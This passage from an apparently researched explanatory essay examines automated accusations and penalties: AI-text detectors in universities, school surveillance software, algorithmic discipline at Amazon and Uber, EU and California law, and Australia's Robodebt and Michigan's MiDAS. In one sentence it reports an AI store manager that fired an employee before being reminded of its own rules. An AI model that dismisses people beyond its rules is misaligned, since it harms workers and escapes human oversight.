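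These results don't carry over to every detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged none of them and another flagged all of them. After professional editors polished the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell by nine percentage points while another's rose by seven. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, likewise found that Pangram made almost no errors, whereas open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78 per cent of human texts.

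So some AI-text detectors now work, though a university can still choose a bad one. Even a good one that wrongly flags none of 495 human-written passages in a test could have a true error rate of about 0.6 per cent, or 600 false flags for every 100,000 essays that students write themselves. Professionals wrote the human passages in Epoch AI's test, and their prose may be easier to recognise as human than a first-year student's.

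Researchers know less about some other groups of writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector for GPT-2 text on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 per cent from general forums. The difference is small, the detector is old, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

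Guilty students can still often escape detection if they make an effort. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the style. The three detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the imitations overall, and at least 24 per cent of those in scientific writing. So the students a detector catches are more likely to be careless than to be the worst offenders.

Even when a flag is correct, the student may not have broken a rule. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, found some AI use in 53.6 per cent of the Australian assignments it checked between October 2025 and April 2026. In 10 per cent, AI had written more than four-fifths of the text. If those figures are roughly right, AI-written text is common enough for most flags from a good detector to be correct.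 But some teachers allow AI for editing or planning, and most detectors struggle with texts that a person and an AI wrote together, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026).

Getting rid of detection software wouldn't end the suspicion. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI but didn't screen essays for it. Each AI-written essay was still associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other differences between applicants. In an experiment, admissions staff gave lower marks to essays they believed to be AI-written. GPTZero classified about a third of the essays they suspected as human-written, so their judgement was much less reliable than a good detector's. The applicants never learned that anyone suspected them, so they had no chance to reply.

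### Thousands of cases at one university

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It did not say how many students it had wrongly accused, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

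One of the accused was Madeleine, a final-year nursing student who was applying for her first job. ACU took six months to clear her. Until then her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is part of why she missed out on a graduate position. Turnitin marked a paramedic student's essay as 84 per cent AI-written, and he sent in dozens of pages to prove his innocence. When he asked for more evidence against him, the university sent him his essay again, without the highlighting.

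ACU's rules should have prevented much of this. The university's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff not to refer a student based on Turnitin's flag alone. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told the ABC that ACU immediately dismissed any case with no other evidence. But emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the flag alone. Both accounts could be true if "immediately" means as soon as an investigator opened the file, by which time a student could have been waiting for months.

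ACU switched off the detector in March 2025 as a trial, according to a staff notice from ACU (2025). Bergin reports that the university had known about problems with it for more than a year.

The University of Melbourne also forbids staff to accuse a student on the basis of Turnitin's report alone. A student there told the magazine Farrago, for its article *The Algorithm on Trial*, that the university had accused them four months after they submitted an essay, citing inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50 per cent. The hearing lasted about five minutes. A staff member admitted that the detection technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the case a week later. One tutor told the magazine that the university pays for 30 minutes of marking per essay, while a proper investigation of possible AI use takes about two hours, which makes it tempting to rely on Turnitin's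 score.

### What a fair finding needs

In the exam example, the flag left the odds of guilt at 18 to 49. To be 95 per cent sure, a panel would need further evidence, independent of the flag, that is about 50 times as likely if the student cheated as if they didn't. Watching the flagged clip again adds little, because whatever misled the software, such as a glance at the door, may also mislead the person watching.

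The signs of AI use that ACU listed for its staff differ widely in strength. Invented references are fairly strong evidence, because language models produce them and honest students seldom do. A very short editing time is weaker evidence, since some students write in one program and paste the result into another. A lack of typing errors is almost worthless as evidence, because word processors have spellcheckers.

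Drafts, editing histories and a conversation about the essay can support either side. In conversation, though, a student who is anxious or speaks English as a second language may explain their own argument badly. A panel can also compare the essay with work the student wrote under supervision. A second detector is a poor substitute for this evidence because detectors may share the same weakness. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 essays.

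The university should gather this evidence before it accuses anyone. ACU instead asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has since stopped. Many honest students have no drafts to show, so failing to prove innocence is not evidence of guilt.

An investigation can also hurt a student before there is a finding, as it hurt Madeleine. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 22 Australian students who had faced misconduct investigations of various kinds. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, and long investigations made the distress worse. The sample is tiny, and the students were recalling how they had felt. A university can at least keep marks like "results withheld" off a transcript until it has decided the case.

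Supervised exams and oral presentations avoid many of these disputes because the teacher can see who is doing the work, but they test different skills from essays. The Melbourne tutor defended the essay as a way of learning to build an argument, which is hard to do in a one-hour exam.

### Monitoring in schools

Schools also use software to look for danger. Gaggle, an American company, scans the documents, emails and chats in pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and sexual content. Its staff check what the software flags and alert the school, and in urgent cases sometimes the police.

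The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts there in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. That rate may be acceptable for a tool meant to find suicidal pupils, if a false alarm leads only to a kind question from a counsellor.

Sometimes an accusation leads to an arrest. The same report described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with classmates. Police arrested her, and according to her mother they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. The software had detected roughly the kind of message it was built to detect, but the adults treated a child's joke as a crime. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have used it as a teachable moment.

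In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved lives, and schools that use such tools often describe pupils whom staff reached in time. But the number alone doesn't show how many of these pupils would otherwise have come to harm, or how many others stopped writing about their feelings because they knew the school was reading. In a 2023 study of such monitoring, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found little evidence about whether it prevents suicide.

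Weapon detection leaves even less time to correct a mistake. In October 2025, an Omnilert camera system flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen's crisp packet as a gun outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff checked the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation and called for help, and armed police handcuffed Allen. Omnilert's system had also missed a real gun nine months earlier, in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, because of where the gunman stood relative to the cameras.

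Behaviour apps such as ClassDojo are much milder. A teacher awards or deducts points, often in front of the class, and the app keeps the total and can share it with parents. The teacher still makes each judgement. But if a school automatically gives a detention at a certain total, the app works like a platform's strike system, and one unfair deduction in September can contribute to a detention in November.

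### Why it matters that children can't easily object

Most children can't leave school or refuse the account or laptop that the school monitors, so they consent to very little by clicking "accept". Adults have more choice because they can leave a platform whose rules they dislike, though leaving has drawbacks.

Children are also badly placed to dispute a mistake. They may not know that they can appeal, or may be afraid to contradict a teacher. Some will confess to something they didn't do to end an unpleasant meeting. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) includes a Reddit post by a pupil who had to explain to several teachers and school board members how AI detectors work. Many other pupils would have accepted the bad grade. Reddit posts aren't a representative sample, but they show that accused children can easily end up having to understand the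 software themselves.

A school therefore has to look for mistakes itself rather than wait for complaints, for example by re-checking a random sample of flags. It should also tell parents about an accusation early and let the child bring an adult who is on their side to a meeting about it. No sanction needs to begin before that meeting unless someone is in immediate danger.

The EU's AI Act gives pupils some protection that doesn't depend on their objecting. It classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. According to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), these rules exist because badly designed systems can infringe the right to education and entrench discrimination.

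The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers camera systems that score how attentive or bored pupils look. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban allow exam software to track where a student is looking, so it may flag a student who repeatedly glances at the floor, as long as it doesn't infer emotions such as anxiety.

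The ban applies only to software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it doesn't cover software that checks the words of a pupil's message for signs of despair.

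## May an algorithm discipline or dismiss a worker?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, measuring performance or disciplining staff. Most people depend on their work for their income, so a mistaken sanction can hurt them more than losing a social media account would. Amazon's warehouses and Uber's ride-hailing app have both used software to turn records of people's work into sanctions:

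| Step | Amazon warehouse | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Time of each scan | Cancelled trips, routes, customer ratings |
| Score | Work rate, minutes without a scan | Matches with fraud rules, average rating |
| Threshold | 30 minutes without a scan in a day, at one site | Secret, for fraud |
| First sanction | Written warning | Temporary suspension |
| Final sanction | Dismissal | Permanent deactivation |

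Deactivation means closing the account through which a platform worker gets jobs. For a driver it is much like dismissal, even where the law treats drivers as self-employed.

### How a gap between scans becomes a warning

Amazon's warehouse workers carry scanners that record when they handle each item. The company's software uses these records to calculate how fast each person works and how long they go without scanning anything, which Amazon calls "time off task". In 2022 the news site Motherboard published internal documents from a New York warehouse. A worker there could get a written warning for 30 minutes off task in one day. Amazon could dismiss a worker for two hours off task in one day, or for 30 minutes on three days within a year.

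Suppose a worker takes 12 minutes to walk to the toilet and back, waits 10 minutes for someone to fix a jammed conveyor belt, and spends 9 minutes helping a new colleague. The scanner correctly records 31 minutes without a scan, and the worker is due a warning despite having done nothing wrong. Amazon expected managers to ask about such gaps, so a sensible manager could have excused these.

In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's productivity-tracking system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The company told The Verge that supervisors could override the system, but how often they did so is unclear. In 2021, Amazon began averaging time off task over a longer period.

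An employer can also set the threshold by comparison, for example by warning the slowest 5 per cent, so somebody always falls below it however hard everyone works. According to a California Senate committee analysis, employers in the state may not penalise warehouse workers for missing a quota that does not leave them time to use the toilet, including a reasonable time to walk there.

### How Uber looks for fraud

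Uber's fraud software applies dozens of rules, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case against Uber. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) describes one rule that looks for drivers who repeatedly cancel trips within a short time, which may indicate "cancellation fraud". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems have also flagged drivers for taking needless detours to raise the fare and for accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

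Each pattern can have an innocent cause. A driver may take a detour because a road is closed, or cancel several trips because passengers brought small children without car seats. The software can record that a driver accepted a trip and then cancelled it, but it can only infer whether the driver ever meant to complete it.

### Fewer shifts instead of a penalty

Software can also reduce a worker's income without anyone calling it discipline. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, gave its riders an "excellence score" based partly on feedback from customers and shops. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so those with low scores had to choose from the remaining shifts.

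Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. It found that the company had not properly explained its algorithmic system to riders or made sure the results were accurate. Riders also had no procedure for reaching a human or contesting a decision, even one that cut them off from work.

The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024 for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. The investigation followed the death of a 26-year-old rider in a road accident during a delivery in Florence. The next day the company sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms.

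### How common is automated discipline?

Nobody seems to have counted how many dismissals software decides. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers and reported in 2025 that 90 per cent of American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include tools that only give instructions or record working hours, so the share of firms that let software discipline workers may be much lower.

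Surveys of drivers are more direct but less representative. Rideshare Drivers United and the civil rights group Asian Law Caucus surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California and reported in 2023 that two-thirds had lost access to an account at least temporarily. Drivers with a grievance are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and an expired document can also cause a suspension.

There is better evidence on monitoring in general. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no sign that monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored them openly and less invasively. These are averages over many kinds of monitoring, and a system that can dismiss people may well cause more stress than one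 that only helps a manager coach them.

### Why the human reviewers at Uber were not enough

Four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, so the case depended on what part Uber's staff had played in the decisions.

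Uber said its software only raised the initial signal. Two members of its risk team then looked at other facts, following internal protocols, and had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 and ruled for three of the four drivers. On paper, Uber's procedure was respectable, but the court wanted evidence that the employees had influenced the result. It found several problems:

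- Uber did not explain how the employees had affected the decisions, and its own privacy statement described deactivation for fraud as automated.
- Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), an account by the group that brought the case.
- The employees worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
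- The messages to these drivers were so general that they did not mention what the drivers had supposedly done.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber blocked a driver, talked to them and only then made a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown that human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Requiring two employees to agree did not change this. If both look at the same records and neither speaks to the driver, they can easily make the same mistake.

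Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and had said what the driver was accused of doing. The court therefore found it plausible that a human had really been involved, and the driver lost. It makes sense to look for an interview, because it gives the driver a chance to mention things like a closed road or a missing car seat. But it is imperfect evidence, since a manager can hold one after making up their mind. It would help to know how often interviews change the outcome.

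The ruling was about how Uber had made its decisions and what it had to tell the drivers. Worker Info Exchange describes the drivers as innocent, but the ruling doesn't establish that, because a company can use an unlawful procedure to dismiss someone who is guilty.

### Explaining a decision without revealing the trade secrets

Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. The court accepted that companies may have secrets to protect, but it did not accept that this justified telling the three drivers nothing. For example, Uber could tell a driver that it had closed the account because of 14 cancellations on a particular evening, without saying how many it normally allows.

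Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, lost a related case on the same day as Uber. Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and kept a profile of their earnings, and used both to decide who got which trips. The court ordered it to disclose meaningful information about both. In the earlier round, in 2021, the District Court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions, according to the drivers' union ADCU. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out that this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision.

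In a third ruling that day, the Court of Appeal treated Uber's pricing similarly. One fare makes little difference to a driver, but the court reasoned that the system prices every trip and that these decisions together determine what the driver can earn. The same reasoning could apply to Foodinho's shifts, because losing every Friday evening amounts to a pay cut, even if losing one is only a nuisance.

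*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) identifies a weakness in the rulings. Companies must explain the factors behind a decision and roughly how much each one counted, but the court limited this duty to fully automated decisions. If a human makes the final decision, the worker may get no explanation of the software, even if its advice was crucial. An employer could therefore escape the duty by adding a reviewer who does just enough that the decision no longer counts as fully automated. Austria's data protection authority read the same GDPR provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that reading.

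### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations in Europe up to 2022. It found that no human was involved when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently deactivated drivers for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case.

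Uber is appealing. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published a total for those, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

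Even a brief suspension can cost a driver a weekend's earnings, but it is easy to justify when a passenger has reported an assault, because the next passenger may be in danger. If Uber only suspects a needless detour, it could hold back the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working while somebody checks.

### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to want such systems. A manager may overlook a friend's lateness and punish somebody else's, whereas software applies the same threshold to both. Software can also act within seconds and find patterns of fraud that no manager would notice among millions of trips.

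Some evidence suggests that automated monitoring improves workers' conduct. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to alert managers to suspected theft by staff. Theft fell and weekly revenue rose by about 7 per cent, mostly because existing staff changed how they worked rather than because restaurants replaced them. The software only flagged suspicious transactions, so employers may be able to get much of the benefit without letting an algorithm discipline or dismiss anyone.

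Consistency also has a drawback, because software that never makes exceptions treats a worker who helped a colleague the same as one who hid in the stockroom. Managers who can override the software can excuse the helpful worker, but they can also excuse their friends. An employer can reduce this favoritism by making managers record their reasons and by checking whose warnings they cancel.

Applying the same threshold to everyone isn't fair if the scores are unfair. If some passengers give lower ratings to drivers with a foreign accent, the software will deactivate more of those drivers.

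### The EU's answer: a human must decide

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through platforms such as Uber. Its rules on algorithmic management protect the self-employed as well as employees. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that is equally harmful. This goes further than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, which has exceptions. Article 10 would also cover Uber's short fraud suspensions. A platform that wants to block a dangerous driver at night will need someone on duty to make the decision.

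The directive also largely closes the gap that Metikoš found. Workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that software took or *supported*, so a platform can't avoid explaining a decision by involving a human in it. When a platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

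But the directive does not explain what it means for a human to "take" a decision. It requires that staff who oversee and evaluate the systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it bars the platform from punishing them for doing so. It doesn't expressly extend these rules to the person who signs off each suspension. A platform might argue that an employee who approves 200 suspensions an hour has taken 200 decisions, but the Uber ruling suggests that a court would ask what the employee actually did.

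The deadlines also start at different times. A platform must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but has two weeks from the worker's request to reply. A driver who asks for a review ten days after the decision could get an answer on day 24, ten days after the correction deadline.

The right to an explanation and review also excludes some "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for traders who reach consumers through online intermediaries. Platforms may try to classify self-employed workers this way. Even if they succeed, a human must still make any decision to suspend a worker.

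### California's answer: a human must corroborate

California's legislature passed the first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in 2025. The bill covered hiring, promotion and discipline, and would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used automated systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He shared the concern about unregulated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even "the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. He also thought the bill failed to address misuse directly and that its broad restrictions could deprive employers of a useful way to reward good workers. He expected forthcoming privacy regulations to deal with some of the same problems.

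The senator behind it, Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 947. The software industry group BSA objected that it would add another set of rules to those already governing such decisions. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under a new California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The employer may rely "primarily" on one if a human corroborates the result and the employee receives a written notice. If the human can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. The law is weaker than the ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

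### What "solely" and "primarily" leave open

The Act defines neither word. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) had already warned employers that SB 7 gave no clear guidance on how to distinguish them.

The clearest example of sole reliance would be an AI that dismisses people itself. The Next Web mentions an AI store manager that fired an employee, though it first needed a reminder of its own rules. Most cases will be less clear, such as when software lists 50 warehouse workers for dismissal and a manager approves the list after a quick look. The Amsterdam court would probably call that decision solely automated, but a Californian employer could say that it relied on both the software and the manager.

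That employer would still have relied primarily on the software, so somebody would have to corroborate each dismissal. But the Act lets that person use the same data that produced the result. A manager could open the scanner records and confirm the 31-minute gap. To find out about the jammed conveyor belt, the manager would have to ask the worker or look at the maintenance log, and the Act requires neither.

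The line between "primarily" and anything less matters even more, because below it the employer doesn't have to provide corroboration or notice. A score might count for 40 per cent of a decision, with attendance and a supervisor's opinion counting for 30 per cent each, which makes the score the largest factor but less than half of the total. Or software might pick 50 people out of 5,000 for investigation, and managers might then decide using only personnel files. The software would have played no part in the final judgement, but nobody would have opened those files without it.

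The Act puts the risk of this uncertainty on the employer. Once an official has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will probably corroborate the system's output and send the notice whenever software played a large part.

| | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
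|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Employees in California |
| What the human does | Takes the decision | Corroborates it, if the employer relied primarily on software |
| What the worker learns | Written reasons | That software was the main basis; a description of their data on request |
| Review afterwards | Written reply within two weeks | No right to one |
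| Penalty | Fines up to the GDPR's limits | $500 per violation |

The two laws protect different people. The directive is written for platforms, so a warehouse employee generally has to rely on the GDPR and national employment law instead. Earlier drafts of SB 947 covered "workers" and "deactivation", but the legislature changed "workers" to "employees" and removed deactivation, apart from one stray mention. Most app drivers in California are independent contractors under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, so the Act doesn't cover them.

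The vetoed SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely or primarily on customer ratings as data for an automated system. SB 947 also dropped that protection, and it lists online customer reviews among the evidence that can corroborate the system's result, so a prejudiced customer could influence both the score and the check on it.

Employees cannot sue under SB 947 themselves, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general or a local prosecutor has to take up the case. They can ask a court for damages as well as the $500 penalty, but for a large employer the penalty alone may cost less than having a manager investigate each dismissal properly.

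## What happens when governments automate penalties?

A driver who loses an Uber account can look for work elsewhere, but people can't switch to another benefits agency or tax office. A government can also collect what it claims they owe by taking money from their wages, bank accounts or benefit payments. Australia and the US state of Michigan both automated accusations against people who had claimed benefits, with disastrous results. Traffic cameras have helped to issue fines for decades with much less trouble, partly because they measure the offence itself.

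### How Robodebt created debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread this income evenly over the fortnights ("income averaging") and compared the result with what the person had reported, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

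Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports that she has no income. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
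| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

The last row uses a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The tax office's figure is correct in this example. Averaging would do no harm if she earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who warned about the method in 2017, thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

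### The recipient had to disprove the debt

An averaged figure could have been a reasonable flag if an official had then found out what the person really earned. Instead, the department told recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, and if they didn't, it decided that they owed the money. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the recipient. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so someone might need payslips from a casual job they had left five years earlier.

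Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging people's income could not establish a debt, and the government had legal advice to the same effect, but it kept the scheme running. People could therefore win their own appeals without stopping the scheme for everyone else.

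About 202,000 other people in the class action had debts that the department calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar records. The Federal Court of Australia thought their claims were weak, even though the same system had prompted many of the enquiries. Using software to choose whom to investigate was much easier to defend than using its estimate as proof of a debt.

### What the Royal Commission found

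A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reproduces a finding that, in one phase of the scheme, no human meaningfully intervened in calculating debts or notifying people of them. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the department had removed its staff from the process so that it could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year.

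The Federal Court of Australia noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt claim. The 2026 settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

The Commission also uncovered evidence that changed the court case. In 2021 a judge approved a A$112 million settlement on top of refunds, and found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After the inquiry, the claimants also alleged misfeasance in public office, the knowing or reckless abuse of official power. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants.

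SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include the A$1.763 billion in debts the government gave up, much of which nobody had ever owed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called on agencies to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and to give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems and said the benefits agency should generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it.

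### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) after a severe recession. In 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024), so it had a strong motive to recover money. MiDAS cost $47 million and began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that it also searched six years of old claims.

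An overpayment is fraud only if the person meant to deceive, and MiDAS had a poor way of establishing that. According to the allegations described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, the software looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire and could record a finding of fraud if no answer arrived within ten days.

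Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work, so their failure to reply was not evidence of dishonesty. The state later admitted that it had imposed large penalties automatically, without a human checking the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment.

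In an initial state review, 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). This is the most widely quoted error rate, and it applies only to the fraud findings in that review, not to all benefit claims handled by MiDAS. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a separate figure of 92 per cent to the state auditor. That figure covers only cases that people appealed.

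The agency's full review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That article gives a reversal rate of 85 per cent for all the cases. Robert Charette's article *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives a more detailed breakdown:

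| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

On those figures, about 70 per cent of all the findings were wrong. The error rate was much lower in cases with human involvement, although the staff may have been given clearer cases. But that process was still indefensible, because 44 per cent of its fraud accusations were wrong.

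The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. One of them, Jason Doss, told Bridge Magazine that having the state take money from his wages was "like being robbed," and he kept a record of every payment.

### The Michigan lawsuits

A federal lawsuit backed by the United Auto Workers union ended in an agreement in early 2017. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, took much longer because the state argued that it did not have to pay damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the state in 2022, and the state then settled for $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reports.

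A judge gave final approval 15 months later. About 3,200 people had joined the class action, a small fraction of those MiDAS had accused. Eligibility depended partly on when the state had first taken their money. Their lawyer said they would all receive more than they had lost, though some had waited nearly nine years.

### Simple rules, large failures

Neither system used modern machine learning. The lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", and MiDAS also applied rules that people had written. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a trained classifier or a language model would be wrong.

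Their procedural failures could happen with any technology. A better model could have estimated fortnightly income much more accurately than averaging did, perhaps by using the work patterns of similar people. But a debt depends on what the particular person earned, and even a good prediction doesn't give an agency legal power to collect money without establishing those earnings. (Whether accuracy can ever justify authority is a separate philosophical question.) A better fraud model would also have done little to help someone who never saw the accusation.

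One advantage of simple rules is that their mistakes are easier to predict and correct. Anyone who reads the averaging formula can work out whom it will wrongly accuse, and correcting the formula fixes every future case. A trained model might make fewer mistakes overall, but ones that are harder to predict.

### What traffic cameras do differently

A speed camera measures a car's speed, which is what the law limits. Some cameras use radar or lasers, while others record a car's number plate at two points and divide the distance between them by the time taken. A car that covers two kilometres in 60 seconds has averaged 120 kilometres an hour.

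Averaging works for speeding because a car that averages 120 km/h where the limit is 100 must have broken the limit at some point. Average income doesn't show whether someone was earning while on benefits, because a person can average A$1,000 a fortnight and still have earned nothing in the fortnights when they claimed.

In many places, a person checks the traffic camera's image and the number plate before a fine goes out. The vehicle's owner can usually see the photograph, name another driver, and take the case to court, where the authorities have to prove the offence. Under Australia's automated debt scheme, benefit recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money.

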